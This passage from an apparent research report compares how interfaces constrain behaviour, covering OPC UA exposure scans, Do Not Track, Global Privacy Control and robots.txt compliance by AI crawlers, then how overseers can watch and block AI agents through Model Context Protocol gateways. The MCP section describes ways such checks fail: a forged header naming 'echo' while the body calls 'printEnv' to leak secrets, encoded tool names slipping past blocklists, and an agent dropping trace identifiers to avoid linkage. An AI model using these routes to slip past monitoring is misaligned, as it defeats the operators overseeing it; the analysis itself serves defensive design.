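| Signing or encryption, but only with outdated algorithms | 280 | 25% |
| At least one recommended set of algorithms | 564 | 51% |
| Recommended algorithms and nothing weaker | 16 | 1.4% |
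| Access to its nodes without a login | 493 | 44% |

In total, 92% of the servers had at least one deficiency, but this figure counts servers with an outdated hash function as well as those without access control. The share without access control, 44% (493 of 1,114), is a better guide to how many were open to misuse. The study's abstract gives this share as 24%, which doesn't match those counts.

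Dahlmanns and colleagues used the names on each server, some of which came from manufacturers or industry standards, to classify 295 of the 493 open servers as production systems and 42 as test systems. They could not classify the other 156. On 90% of the open servers, an anonymous user could read more than 97% of the nodes. A third let anonymous users write to more than 10% of the nodes, and one writable node was called `rSetFillLevel`. On 61%, anonymous users could run most of the functions, though no function's name suggested that it would directly move a machine. The researchers didn't test any writes, so they couldn't determine how many physical processes a stranger could have disrupted.

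The researchers also found the same certificate on 385 devices in 24 separate networks. An attacker who extracted the secret key from one device could impersonate all the others. The manufacturer blamed distributors and operators who did not read or understand the manual. It sent its customers security information in June 2020, but there was no visible change three months later.

Servers on the public internet may not be typical. A company that keeps its servers behind a firewall may be more careful in general, or it may trust the firewall and leave OPC UA's own checks off.

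The security company Bitsight measured exposure again from June 2024 to June 2025. Pinto reports 14,220 devices, of which 7,358 (52%) allowed anonymous access. Among the 11,206 that reported their security modes, 29% offered only None, up from 24% in 2020, and 74% offered only None or outdated algorithms, up from 49%.

That does not prove that security got worse. Bitsight added up a year of scans, while the 2020 figures come from a single week, and Pinto does not mention leaving out servers that only direct clients elsewhere. About 800 devices ran open-source libraries that researchers often use for honeypots (decoys that attract attackers). Pinto also writes that 80% of the devices send data in plaintext, but 80% is the share that allow None, and most of those also offer a protected mode. Still, nothing in the results suggests that the problem has gone away. Few operators would have a record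 of misuse, since only 375 of the 7,358 open devices reported that auditing was on.

Bitsight's *2026 Global State of ICS/OT Exposure* gives a more recent but broader figure of around 170,000 exposed systems a month across 13 industrial protocols for most of 2025, after a peak in January.

### Products and manuals that lead to weak settings

Operators are only partly responsible for these results. Erba and colleagues judged 22 commercial products by their manuals and tested 26 servers and clients that they built with 16 free software libraries.

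| Main problem | Number (of 48) |
|---|---|
| No security features at all | 7 |
| No trust list, or no instructions for using one | 11 |
| Trust list off by default | 8 |
| Instructions to accept certificates that arrive over an unprotected connection | 12 |
| None of these | 10 |

Mitsubishi and National Instruments told users in their manuals to choose None. Siemens's instructions had the server accept every certificate unless the user set up a trust list. Mitsubishi's and Siemens's products both had OPC Foundation certification, so certification did not ensure safe instructions. The manuals are from 2020 or earlier, so some of this may be out of date. Honeywell's product had no OPC UA security at the time, but the company added it after an early version of the study appeared.

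Weak instructions can spread from one supplier to many manufacturers. Four of the products used software from a company called Codesys, and all four had copied its insecure procedure for exchanging certificates. More than 400 device makers rely on that software.

The BSI studies suggest that the specification is sound. *OPC UA Security Analysis* (Damm, Gappmeier and colleagues, 2017) led the OPC Foundation to adjust it, and neither that study nor its successor found a fundamental flaw. But in the 2022 survey, half the participants said that their product left security off by default or had no defined default. Depending on the check, 36% to 86% of products included individual certificate checks that the standard requires.

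vom Dorp and colleagues also reviewed open62541, a widely used open-source library. They rated the quality of its code very highly, but its defaults were weak. A developer had to turn encryption on when building the software, and the standard functions for checking permissions were placeholders that allowed everything. Unless a product's developer replaced them, Maria's colleague could change the oven's temperature too.

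### Why operators leave protections off

There is little direct evidence of why operators choose their settings, because the BSI surveyed mostly product makers and a scan shows only the settings themselves. The technical obstacles are clearer.

One reason is old equipment. Pinto could date the software on 3,018 of the open devices, and its median age was 5.6 years. In the BSI survey, over a quarter of products did not support the 2017 version of OPC UA, and about 30% of participants did not plan to update. Some old clients can't handle newer algorithms or longer keys, so a server that requires them would cut those clients off. Eleven survey participants said users of their product could not replace its certificate.

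Certificates also take a lot of work to manage. Suppose a factory has 5 control-room programs that each connect to 40 machines, and every application has its own self-signed certificate. Each program must trust 40 certificates and each machine must trust 5, which makes 400 trust-list entries in total. When one program gets a new certificate, someone has to update all 40 machines. If a central authority signed all the certificates, each of the 45 applications would need to trust only that authority. OPC UA defines a server that can distribute certificates automatically, but Erba and colleagues found support for it in only 5 of their 48 cases.

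If the operator disables None on the oven while the program that controls the baking schedule still connects with None, the server will refuse the connection and production may stop. The operator has to find and test every connection first, or wait for a planned shutdown. The benefit of disabling None is harder to see, because an unprotected oven works normally until someone misuses it.

*How secure is your industrial network?* (Dahlmanns 2020) proposes software that makes insecure settings difficult to choose. Bosch Rexroth had already done part of this, since its product did not offer the None setting. But its manual had users accept certificates that arrived over an unprotected connection, so an operator could approve an attacker's certificate by mistake. The server would then accept the attacker's program as a trusted client.

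## When does an interface become binding, and when is it ignored?

An OPC UA server can block a stranger from changing an oven's temperature, but many operators run servers that allow it. Comparing OPC UA with the other three cases suggests five conditions that help determine whether an interface limits what people do in practice.

| Condition | Kubernetes admission control | Open Policy Agent | AUTOSAR | OPC UA |
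|---|---|---|---|---|
| The relevant actions must pass through it | Yes for changes to the cluster, no for reads | Only if the application asks it | Yes on the Classic Platform, later on the Adaptive Platform | Only if the machine accepts no other protocol |
| It carries the facts a rule needs | A pod's settings, but not earlier actions | Whatever the application's developers send | Whether data are intact and on time, but not whether the car should brake | The user, the item and the new value |
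| It can refuse | Yes | No, the application has to | Some checks can, others only report | Yes |
| Protection is on by default | Late, and it allows everything until someone picks a level | Never, since someone has to write the rules | Partly: programs need declared connections, but carmakers choose many other checks | Late, and older products may differ |
| Auditors, customers or laws ask for it | Late, mostly as guidance | No law does | Contracts for safety, and later UN rules for security | For the protocol, but rarely for the use of its protections |

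The first three conditions depend on an interface's design, and Kubernetes and OPC UA largely met them early. OPA still relies on other software to refuse actions. The last two conditions depend more on vendors, operators and regulators, and each of the four cases met at least one of them late or not at all.

### Why early choices last

A design can outlast the reasons for it. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, traces the QWERTY keyboard to an 1870s typewriter whose typebars jammed when struck in quick succession. At the start of the 1880s, the United States had only about 5,000 QWERTY machines, and rival designs soon avoided the jams. But touch typing, which arrived late in that decade, was adapted to QWERTY from the start. Between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of machines without typebars began to offer QWERTY too.

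David gives three reasons why QWERTY persisted. First, employers valued a keyboard more if many typists knew it, and more typists learned it if many employers had it. This is a network effect, in which each user gains when others use a compatible product. Second, the cost of using the whole system fell as more people joined. Third, manufacturers could rearrange the keys cheaply, but trained typists could not easily relearn them. This switching cost protected QWERTY's installed base, the people and machines already committed to it.

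Small early differences can therefore matter a lot. David compares the process to drawing from an urn of colored balls. Suppose the urn holds one red ball and one blue ball, and after each draw someone returns the ball and adds another of the same color. If the first ball is red, the chance that the next is red rises from 1/2 to 2/3. In this simple version, the final share of red could be anything. If the more common color gains a large enough extra advantage, one color ends up with nearly all the balls, but nobody can predict which one.

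Kyverno, Gatekeeper and other checkers read the fields of the Kubernetes AdmissionReview message, and companies have written rules that refer to those fields. New checkers make the message more useful to operators, and developers have more reason to support it as more operators use it.

Critics have seriously contested the facts of David's QWERTY history and of similar cases, such as VHS and Beta videotapes, as Klein (2007) notes in *Paul David on Path Dependence*. David concedes that one story can't show how common the pattern is. Part of the dispute is about whether the winning design was worse than its rivals, but for a de facto rule, it matters more that an early design persists.

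### Changing an interface after adoption

*Installed Base and Compatibility* (Farrell and Saloner, 1986) considers what happens when users have to move to a new standard gradually. The first to move suffer most from the temporary incompatibility, which can produce "excess inertia". A new standard can also spread too readily, because the harm to users left behind on the old one doesn't fall on those who adopt it. The paper calls this "excess momentum".

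Suppose 100 companies use the same interface, and each gains 1 unit of value for every other company that uses it. A new interface is worth an extra 20 units to each company, and switching costs 10. If everyone switched, each company would be 10 units better off. But the first company to switch alone would also lose 99 units of compatibility, leaving it 89 units worse off.

A company gains by switching only after 45 of the other 99 have moved. It would then have 45 + 10 = 55 units with the new interface and 54 with the old one. Each further move makes the old interface less useful, so even a company that preferred it might have to follow. Until 45 have moved, staying put is what *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence* describes as a Nash equilibrium, in which no company gains by moving alone, even though all would gain by moving together.

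The theory predicts that users will readily accept additions that older software can ignore. A change that cuts off existing partners should stall unless both versions can run side by side, or one organization can move many users at once. Parts that few people use should be easier to replace. Kubernetes fits this prediction because it removed the little-used PodSecurityPolicy but kept the AdmissionReview message.

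In online advertising, the Interactive Advertising Bureau (IAB), an industry body, defines codes that tell advertisers whether a visitor has opted out of the sale of their data. It retired one code in January 2024 in favor of a more detailed one. *One String to Rule Them All* (Aziz and Wilson, 2026) found that in August 2025, 1,305 of 7,403 major websites still had the old interface, 1,094 had the new one, and 843 had both. Keeping both avoids cutting off partners, but the two codes sometimes disagree on the same site.

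A safer default is especially hard to introduce late because it can break systems that already work, as turning off OPC UA's None mode can. Designers can add an optional check at any time, but operators can leave it off.

### Do Not Track

Do Not Track is a test case for these conditions in which the signal could not block anything. When the setting was on, the browser added one line to each request it sent to a website. The site received that line along with the visitor's other data and decided whether to respect it. *SoK* (2025), a survey of research on web tracking, dates the proposal to 2009 and notes that every major browser adopted the signal, but no law required sites to follow it.

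Many advertising companies said they did not know what the signal meant. Yahoo's chief privacy officer reportedly said so in 2011, according to *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025), which was written during the dispute. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which publishes web standards, later defined the signal in detail. The definition would have required advertisers and other third parties to stop linking a person's activity across sites, except for purposes such as security and billing. W3C's *Tracking Compliance and Scope* (2019) reports that the group ended this work because too few companies had adopted it, so an unclear definition can't have been the only obstacle.

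Turning the signal on by default made matters worse. *Remarks on the Relevance of Privacy Expectations for Default Opt-out Settings* (2026) recounts that when Microsoft did this in Internet Explorer 10, the Digital Advertising Alliance told companies they did not have to honor a signal the browser had set automatically. A protective default works when the interface can enforce it, but the browser could not enforce this one, and the default gave recipients a reason to say that the user had not chosen anything.

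*An Automated Approach to Auditing Disclosure of Third-Party Data Collection* (Libert, 2018) examined the privacy policies of more than 200,000 websites. Only 7% mentioned Do Not Track, and most of those said the site ignored it. None of 25 prominent data collectors promised to honor it without qualification. *Whose Hands Are in the Finnish Cookie Jar?* (2018) found no noteworthy difference in the number of third-party cookies between having Do Not Track on and off.

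### Global Privacy Control

Global Privacy Control (GPC), which began in 2020, works in almost the same way. The browser adds the line `Sec-GPC: 1` to its requests, and again the site decides how to respond. But in California, a business covered by the state's privacy law must treat the signal as a request to stop selling and sharing the visitor's data, and must comply within 15 business days, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *An Overview of the History, Laws, and Technology Behind Opt-out Preference Signals* (2026). At least eleven other states require businesses to honor such signals.

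California has reached settlements with Sephora, Disney and others over GPC. In *Websites' Global Privacy Control Compliance at Scale and over Time*, Hausladen, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how many sites recorded the opt-out when a browser sent the signal. The table combines their results with those of Aziz and Wilson and of an earlier study they cite.

| Date | Sites counted | Recorded the opt-out |
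|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | Sites with a "Do Not Sell" link | 12% |
| December 2023 | Sites that appeared to sell or share data and used at least one of four kinds of opt-out record | 44% (1,411 of 3,226) |
| April 2024 | The same | 45% (1,620 of 3,566) |
| August 2025 | Sites with the IAB's old code | 47% (610 of 1,310) |
| August 2025 | Sites with the IAB's new code | 47% (515 of 1,092) |

The samples differ, so the rise from 12% may partly reflect a change of method. The later rows also leave out sites that keep no such record. In Hausladen and colleagues' study, these made up about two-thirds of the sites that appeared to sell or share data.

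Recording an opt-out doesn't ensure that advertisers receive it. With GPC on, Aziz and Wilson found an opt-out code in 45.3% of requests to the advertising company 3Lift, but in only 6.2% of those to Criteo. They also counted tracking pixels, which are invisible images that report a visit. Across GPC and two other ways of opting out, only 5–7% of sites stopped loading these pixels, and 29–38% loaded at least as many as before. Some of this may be legal, because a company can still receive data as a contractor that can't use it for its own business. The contracts that would show this are private.

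Enforcement is easiest where outsiders can see a violation. A privacy officer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *California Pushes Companies to Bolster Data Sharing Opt Outs* says most regulators can now check whether a website honors GPC. Hausladen and colleagues say regulators have no comparable way to audit what advertising networks do with the data. They recommend concentrating enforcement on big publishers, which tend to use the same opt-out codes on all their sites, so one correction can affect many visitors.

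Neither Do Not Track nor Global Privacy Control (GPC) can block anything, so their different results suggest that a law can partly replace the ability to block. The comparison is imperfect because GPC also has a narrower and clearer meaning, and many sites now use software that can process it automatically.

### robots.txt

A website uses a text file called robots.txt to tell crawlers (programs that download web pages automatically) which pages each may visit. Compliance is voluntary, and a crawler that never reads the file can still download everything. The convention dates from 1994, and the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, formally adopted it in 2022.

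In *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2024) used their own sites to test whether AI crawlers obey robots.txt. Of the eight crawlers whose behavior they could determine, seven obeyed it, including those from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Amazon and Apple, while ByteDance's did not.

Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) got less encouraging results from 130 bots that visited 36 websites at their institution, reported in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*. On one busy site, they posted three increasingly strict versions of robots.txt for two weeks each, and compliance fell as the rules became stricter. AI search crawlers rarely checked the file. This partly conflicts with Liu and colleagues, who found that Amazon's and Apple's search crawlers complied. Malicious bots sometimes use a compliant crawler's name, which may explain some of the difference.

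A change in the file's purpose may help explain this pattern. Sites first used it to reduce the load on their servers, so it was mainly what Lessig calls a coordinating standard, and crawlers had little reason to break it. Many sites now use it to withhold text and images from AI companies that want them. This makes it a regulating standard, but it still has no means of enforcement.

Both tests ended in March 2025, so crawlers may behave differently now. Kim and colleagues describe the file as not legally binding, but *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) cites an argument that ignoring it may have legal consequences. Site owners still use it. Liu and colleagues found that over 10% of popular sites explicitly disallowed AI crawlers, although some had since removed the restrictions, probably after licensing deals.

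A site can instead put a service such as Cloudflare in front of its server to refuse requests from crawlers. The service can enforce the site's rules, but only against requests it can tell apart. Google lets sites opt out of AI training by naming "Google-Extended" in robots.txt, but no crawler uses that name when it visits. The service therefore has no separate training crawler to refuse, and the site has to rely on Google to follow the file.

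### Selection and reverse causation

The conditions come from the four cases in the first table, all of which lasted, so the table can't show that the conditions explain their success. Failed interfaces provide a better test. The Platform for Privacy Preferences, published in 2002, let websites describe their data practices in a form that browsers could read. *SoK* attributes its failure to complexity and low adoption, while *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) attributes it to the lack of enforcement. Site owners use the NoAI tag to ask crawlers not to use a page for AI training, but the tag can't enforce that request either. Liu and colleagues found it on only 17 of the 10,000 popular sites they checked in October 2024.

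PodSecurityPolicy is a more informative failure because it could reject pods and US agencies recommended it, yet it was too disruptive to turn on by default. robots.txt has lasted for over thirty years even though it cannot block crawlers, so survival alone doesn't make an interface binding. A fairer test would be to list all the interfaces of one kind proposed in a given year, score each on the five conditions, and check years later which ones limited behavior.

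Another objection is that demand for a rule may shape the interface, rather than the reverse, and this clearly happens. California passed its privacy law in 2018, and the IAB introduced its first code for it in 2019. AUTOSAR added permission checks when cars began to need software that could change after the sale.

But GPC also shaped the rules that followed. The signal identifies a browser, not a person, so a business must apply the opt-out to that browser or device and any profile linked to it, but to the person only if it knows who they are. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2026) covers signals in "a format commonly used and recognized by businesses", which favors designs that are already widespread. The proposal would recognize GPC by name. The agency, also known as CalPrivacy (2026), opened a formal comment period on it on 4 December.

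To separate the two directions, researchers need cases where only one side changes. They could send the same GPC signal from California and from a state without such a law, then compare how the same sites respond. A difference would suggest that the law affects their response, though similar responses might only mean that companies apply California's rule everywhere.

Testing whether the interface influences companies' rules requires a case where the interface changes while demand stays the same. Kubernetes 1.37 stopped sending six kinds of review request to outside checkers, for reasons unrelated to any company's rules. If companies that had rules about those requests rebuild those rules elsewhere, demand was the stronger influence, but if the rules disappear, the interface was.

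California will soon provide another test. Californians already have the right to opt out, and from 1 January 2027 browsers must let them send an opt-out signal. If many more people then use that right, they weren't using it before because they lacked the interface.

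## What can an overseer see and stop through the Model Context Protocol?

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agent programs to tools and data. When an agent calls a tool, the message includes the tool's name and the arguments, and many rules about agents can't be applied without this information. A company can route the messages through a gateway that records or blocks them. But MCP does not require a gateway, and a gateway covers only what agents do through MCP.

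### One email, message by message

In MCP's terms, the agent program is the host. It runs a separate client for each server it connects to, and a server is a program that offers tools, such as a mailbox or a database. Suppose a user at example.com asks an agent to email a price list to Ana at rival.com:

1. The client sends the mail server a `tools/list` request.
2. The server replies with its tools, including `send_email`. Each entry has a name, a description and a schema that defines the arguments.
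3. The host passes this list to the model, which writes a tool call for `send_email`.
4. The host may ask the user to approve the call.
5. The client sends the server a `tools/call` request.
6. The server sends the email and returns a result, which the host passes to the model.

If the server is on another computer, the request in step 5 looks like this, apart from some metadata about the client:

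```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Mcp-Name: send_email
Mcp-Method: tools/call
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28

{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 2, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "send_email",
            "arguments": {"to": "ana@rival.com",
                          "subject": "Prices",
                          "body": "Our new price list is..."}}}
```

The lines above the gap are headers, and the part below is the body. A gateway that reads the body can find Ana's address and refuse the call. It can also remove something from the result before the model reads it. What an overseer can see depends on where the check runs:

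| Where the check runs | The user's request | The call and its arguments | Calls to other servers | What the server does next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the agent program | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| At a gateway | No | Yes | Only if they use the same gateway | No |
| In the server | No | Yes | No | Yes |

A client can also start a server on the user's own computer and exchange messages with it directly. Those messages never cross the network, so a gateway elsewhere doesn't receive them.

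### What MCP requires and what it recommends

The specification marks requirements with "MUST" and recommendations with "SHOULD". Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) recommends but does not require that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, so a host that emails Ana without asking anyone still complies.

| Subject | Required | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Nothing | Let a person refuse calls, confirm sensitive ones and see the arguments first |
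| Access | Servers control access and limit how often clients call tools | Servers authenticate all connections |
| Data | Servers check inputs and clean up outputs | Clients check results before the model reads them |
| Records | Nothing | Clients log their use of tools |

Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026), which covers servers reached over a network, recommends authentication but doesn't require it. This fits oddly with the requirement to control access, since a server that can't identify its callers can only apply the same limits to everyone.

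A requirement also helps only if someone can tell when software breaks it. A server can reject a badly formed request, but a client can't see whether the server limits how often others call it. The standard tool call has no field for recording a person's approval, so a gateway can't block unapproved calls unless the company adds such a record itself.

Servers can attach annotations to a tool, for example to indicate that it only reads data. Clients must treat these annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, because a malicious server could label a tool that deletes files as read-only. A server's name is also a weak basis for a rule, since two servers can have the same name.

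Saved approvals have a similar problem. A server may change its tools at any time, and a call identifies a tool only by name. If a user has chosen "always allow" for `send_email` and the server later changes that tool so it also sends a copy of each email to someone else, the old approval still applies.

### What the July 2026 release changed

The current version of MCP came out on 28 July 2026. Before then, a client and server opened a connection with an exchange of messages, and the server could issue a session identifier that the client repeated on later requests. The new version removes both (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2026). Each request now carries everything the server needs to process it, so a company can run many copies of a server and send any request to any copy.

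This makes it harder to enforce rules about sequences of actions, such as "send no external email after reading a customer file". A gateway could previously use the session identifier to group an agent's calls to a server, but now it needs another way to connect the email with the earlier read.

The gateway could use the authenticated user's identity. But if one of that user's agents reads a customer file, it would block external email from all the user's agents.

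The gateway could instead use a trace identifier, for which MCP now defines a standard place. An agent program can put the same identifier on every call in a task, and each server can pass it on. PPC Land describes how an investigator can then follow one tool call through the host, the server and the systems behind it. However, the agent program chooses the identifier. If it starts a new trace before sending the email, or leaves the identifier out, the gateway can't link the email to the earlier calls. Trace identifiers are therefore more useful for investigating actions than for blocking them.

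Traces don't replace a full record. *Governance as Infrastructure* (Nwodo and Garg, 2026) points out that companies often keep traces for only a short time and for only a sample of requests. It recommends a lasting record of every request, marked with its trace identifier. The gateway should write records too, because a call that it refuses never reaches the server and so doesn't appear in the server's log.

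#### Handles

Some tools rely on information from earlier calls. Without sessions, the server returns a handle, an identifier that the model includes as an argument in later calls. In the specification's example, one tool creates a shopping basket and returns the handle `bsk_a1b2c3`, and another uses that handle to add an item to the basket.

A gateway can see the handle and use it to connect calls that concern the same basket. But a call that uses a handle may also leave out information the gateway needs. Suppose the mail server has one tool that creates a draft addressed to Ana and another that sends it. The final call might contain only `{"draft_id": "d_81"}`. To enforce its rule about outside addresses, the gateway has to check the address when the agent creates the draft, or store the address with the draft's ID. If the user wrote the draft in an ordinary mail program, the address never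 passed through the gateway.

Handles also need protection. If anyone who guesses `d_81` can send the draft, the server has a new security hole. MCP advises servers to check on every call that the caller is allowed to use the handle. A server without authentication can't do that, so it should issue handles that expire and are hard to guess.

#### Questions in the middle of a call

A server can now answer a tool call with a request for more input, such as the user's confirmation that an email should go outside the company. The client collects the answer and resends the original call with the answer attached. This resembles the "ask" reply in Claude Code's hooks, and it suits human approval better than a Kubernetes webhook does, because no connection has to stay open while the person decides.

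The server usually decides when to ask. A gateway that answers on the server's behalf could presumably ask too, which would let a company add its own questions. Either way, the answer comes from the client, and MCP doesn't prove that a person gave it. For example, a host could be set to accept everything.

Sending the call again creates another risk, which TinyFish discusses. If the server had already sent the email, Ana might get two copies. The US National Security Agency noted in May 2026 that MCP does not itself ensure that a repeated request has the same effect as a single one, so the server's developer has to prevent duplicates.

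### Why headers cannot justify an approval

Since July, clients that use MCP over a network must copy the method and the tool's name into headers. A gateway can then route requests or count calls to a particular tool without reading the request body. Model Context Protocol (2026), the release announcement, also says that gateways can "authorize on headers directly".

Relying on the header alone is risky because the client writes both the header and the body. *MCP goes stateless with headers. Do you need an MCP-native data plane?* (Posta, 2026) describes a gateway that allows only a harmless tool called `echo`. An attacker sends a request with `echo` in the header and `printEnv` in the body. The gateway reads the header and forwards the request. If the server acts on the body without comparing the two, it returns its environment variables, which often include passwords and keys.

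The new specification addresses this attack by requiring any server that reads the body to reject the request if the header doesn't match. But a gateway that relies on this check depends on every server behind it to perform the check, and older versions of MCP did not require it. Posta's false request also leaves out the header that gives the protocol version. A server that still supports the oldest clients may treat such a request as coming from a March 2025 client, to which the new check doesn't apply. MCP therefore advises gateways that make decisions from headers to reject requests that give an old protocol version or none.

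Even when a header is accurate, a gateway can misapply a rule if it doesn't decode the header first. Clients can encode names that contain unusual characters, and in encoded form `send_email` would become `=?base64?c2VuZF9lbWFpbA==?=`. A gateway that compared only this raw text with a list of forbidden tools would let the call through. With a list of permitted tools, it would refuse the call, which is the advantage that Saltzer and Schroeder saw in such lists.

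The headers also normally leave out the arguments, so they don't show that Ana works at rival.com. A server can request that clients copy chosen arguments into headers, but this wouldn't help much with email. Lists can't be copied this way, so it fails for any mail tool that accepts several recipients in one field. MCP also discourages copying personal data, because other equipment on the network may read it.

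Tigera's *The New MCP Headers Are a Gift to Gateways* sensibly argues that a gateway can refuse a call based on the header alone but should read the body before allowing a sensitive call. Refusing on the header alone is reasonable because the server should reject a request with a false header anyway. Posta works on agentgateway, a product that reads bodies, and so has an interest in this conclusion, but the `printEnv` example holds for any gateway.

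### When a server calls a model itself

MCP servers sometimes need a language model. The mail server, for example, might use one to summarize a long conversation. MCP's Sampling feature lets the server send its request for the model to the client, which passes it to the model the user has set up. The server's developer doesn't need an account with a model provider or pay for the model's use, as noze's *MCP 2026-07-28* explains.

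The July release deprecated Sampling and told developers to call model providers directly. In the mail example, the difference for an overseer would be:

| | With Sampling | With a direct call |
|---|---|---|
| Who contacts the model provider | The agent program | The mail server |
| Can the agent program see the text sent to the model? | Yes | No |
| Can it refuse that request? | Yes | No |
| Who chooses the model | The agent program | The server's developer |

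After the change, the client sees a request to summarize the conversation and later receives a summary. It can't see which provider received the customer's emails or what instructions the server added. It can still refuse the tool call, but only before the server contacts the provider.

There were good reasons to remove Sampling. Jaiswal (2026), in *MCP 2026-07-28*, explains that it made it hard to work out who trusted whom, because servers sent requests back to the client's model. A malicious server could also have used it to run its own prompts at the user's expense. Sampling never gave an overseer a complete view, since servers could always contact a provider directly. But an overseer could inspect the requests that did go through Sampling, and its removal leaves servers only the direct route, which an overseer can't inspect.

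Sampling will keep working until at least July 2027. A company that runs the mail server itself can also limit the server's network connections. If another company runs it, a contract may be the only control left.

### The interceptor proposal

Companies that want to check MCP messages have built many separate gateways and add-ons. Bloomberg (2026) lists Amazon's AgentCore, Claude Code's hooks and OpenAI's guardrails among the existing mechanisms. A check written for one of them usually doesn't work in another, so a company with four such products and five checks may need 20 versions of its checks. If the products and checks all used a common interface, the company would need nine connections, one for each product and each check.

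SEP-1763, a proposed extension to MCP, would create that interface. An interceptor is a program that receives a message at a chosen moment, such as before a client sends a tool call or after the result comes back. The current proposal has two types:

- A validator inspects the message and passes or fails it.
- A mutator changes the message, for example by removing an account number.

An earlier draft had a third type for logging, which was replaced with an audit mode for both validators and mutators. In this mode, a validator records what it would have refused but lets the message through. A mutator computes its change without applying it, so an operator can see what the change would have done.

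#### Order at a trust boundary

A trust boundary is a point where a message passes between systems that different people control. The order in which interceptors run there depends on the direction of the message, according to MCP Hangar's *ADR-005* (2026), which describes how one gateway is adopting the draft:

- **Before sending:** mutators run, then validators, and then the message leaves.
- **After receiving:** validators run, then mutators, and then the software uses the message.

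Suppose an agent's email to Ana contains a customer's account number. Before the client sends the call, a mutator removes the number. A validator then checks the edited version that the server will get. When a web page arrives from another server, a validator can check it for planted instructions before anything else processes it. A mutator can then shorten the page for the model.

For received messages, the validator runs before the mutator, so if the mutator decodes an attachment, the validator doesn't see the decoded text. An operator would have to add a later check to inspect it. When several mutators apply, they run in order of priority number, lowest first, so the result can depend on numbers chosen by different teams.

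#### What happens when an interceptor fails

Each interceptor has its own `failOpen` setting, so an operator could let messages through when a logging program crashes but stop them when the program that looks for account numbers crashes. MCP Hangar's gateway had only a single such setting when it began to adopt the draft, so an operator would have had to either let a crashed logger stop all the agents' work or let every message through when a more important check failed.

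#### Comparison with Kubernetes

The design has a lot in common with Kubernetes admission control:

| | Kubernetes admission control | MCP interceptors (draft) |
|---|---|---|
| Edits a request | Mutating webhook | Mutator |
| Refuses a request | Validating webhook | Validator |
| Order | Edits, then checks | The same before sending, the reverse after receiving |
| Selects requests by | Operation, type of object, namespace and labels | Type of message, and whether it is a request or a response |
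| Covers reads | No | Yes, including the data returned |
| Trial use | Audit and warning levels, or Gatekeeper's dry run | Audit mode |
| If the checker fails | `failurePolicy`: Ignore or Fail | `failOpen`: true or false |
| How checkers become known | An operator registers them with the API server | Software asks for them with `interceptors/list` |
| Who must call them | The API server, for every matching request | Whichever program the operator sets up to do so |

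Interceptors can inspect what an agent reads, unlike Kubernetes admission webhooks, which can't check requests to read Secrets. A company could use an interceptor to block a customer file before the model sees it.

The last row shows the main weakness. MCP has no equivalent of the Kubernetes API server, which calls the matching webhooks itself. Interceptors can block calls if an operator puts them in a gateway that receives all of an agent's MCP traffic. If the operator instead relies on the agent program to call each interceptor, a program that doesn't support the extension will skip them all. The proposal would make checks easier to reuse, but the operator would still have to make the agent's actions pass through them.

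The Model Context Protocol's *Interceptors Charter* also excludes the internal workings of hooks in products such as Claude Code, but it covers calls to language models, including those made outside MCP. Intercepting these calls could restore some of the visibility lost with Sampling, but only if the server's operator agreed to run interceptors on the server's model calls.

#### Status

The proposal dates from November 2025. Its developers closed the original version on 22 April 2026, a day after a working group received its charter, and replaced it with a revised text. In July the charter still listed the proposal as a draft, and the release that month did not include it.

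Some developers have started building interceptors without waiting for the proposal to be approved. MCP Hangar had built the two-type model and the `interceptors/list` method by May, although its developers expected to adapt their code as the proposal changed. The early Go version, pkg.go.dev's *MCP Interceptors* (2026), had to include its own modified copy of the MCP software because the official one had no interceptor methods. WorkOS reports that other systems already use the pattern in production and that their problems are influencing the draft. As with QWERTY, early use may make some choices hard to reverse before anyone formally approves them.

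### Should a gateway hide a tool or refuse its use?

If an agent isn't allowed to use a tool, some gateways remove it from the tool list, while others leave it there and refuse the call.

Posta favors hiding the tools a user isn't allowed to call. If a user may use only 2 of a server's 100 tools, a model that sees all 100 would waste time trying the others. An attacker could also use the full list to choose targets. agentgateway answers a forbidden call with "Unknown tool", as if the tool didn't exist. Red Hat's *Identity based filtering of MCP tool list response* also gives the practical reason that filtering keeps agents from attempting calls that will fail.

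A caller who already knows a hidden tool's name can still try it, so the gateway has to block the call as well as hide the tool. Zuplo does both in an example with the payment company Stripe. The agent gets seven tools that read data, but it can't see the tool that issues refunds in the list or call it by name.

Pomerium's rule for individual tools, by contrast, acts only on `tools/call` and doesn't filter the tool list, according to iximiuz Labs' *Lesson in Securing MCP Servers and MCP Apps with Pomerium*. Leaving tools visible has some advantages over hiding them. A user who learns that a tool exists can ask for access. The company also gets a record when an agent attempts something forbidden, which may be the first sign that someone has planted instructions in a document. And an honest explanation of the refusal can steer the agent back to permitted actions, as it often did in FORGE's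 airline tests. An "Unknown tool" error might instead lead the agent to look for another way to do the forbidden thing.

Many rules also can't be enforced by hiding tools from the list. If an agent may email colleagues but not Ana, `send_email` has to stay visible, and the gateway can decide whether to allow a call only once it has the recipient's address. Hiding makes most sense for tools a user is never allowed to use, and refusing with an explanation makes most sense for tools that are allowed in some cases.

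A gateway that filters lists must also keep each user's list separate. MCP now lets servers mark a list as "public", which allows shared systems to store it and give it to other users. Nwodo and Garg warn that marking a list this way would reveal one user's tools to another if the list depends on permissions. A stored list can also be out of date. In the specification's example, a list counts as fresh for five minutes, so an agent might still see a tool for several minutes after losing access to it.

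### How widely do people use MCP, and how many servers require a login?

The usual measure of adoption is the number of times developers and their systems download MCP's software development kits (SDKs), the code libraries for building clients and servers:

| Date | Downloads per month | Source |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 97 million | Anthropic, as reported by Digital Applied |
| April 2026 | 110 million | MCP's co-creator David Soria Parra, as reported by Digital Applied |
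| July 2026 | Over 400 million | Anthropic |
| July 2026 | Close to 500 million | MCP's release announcement |

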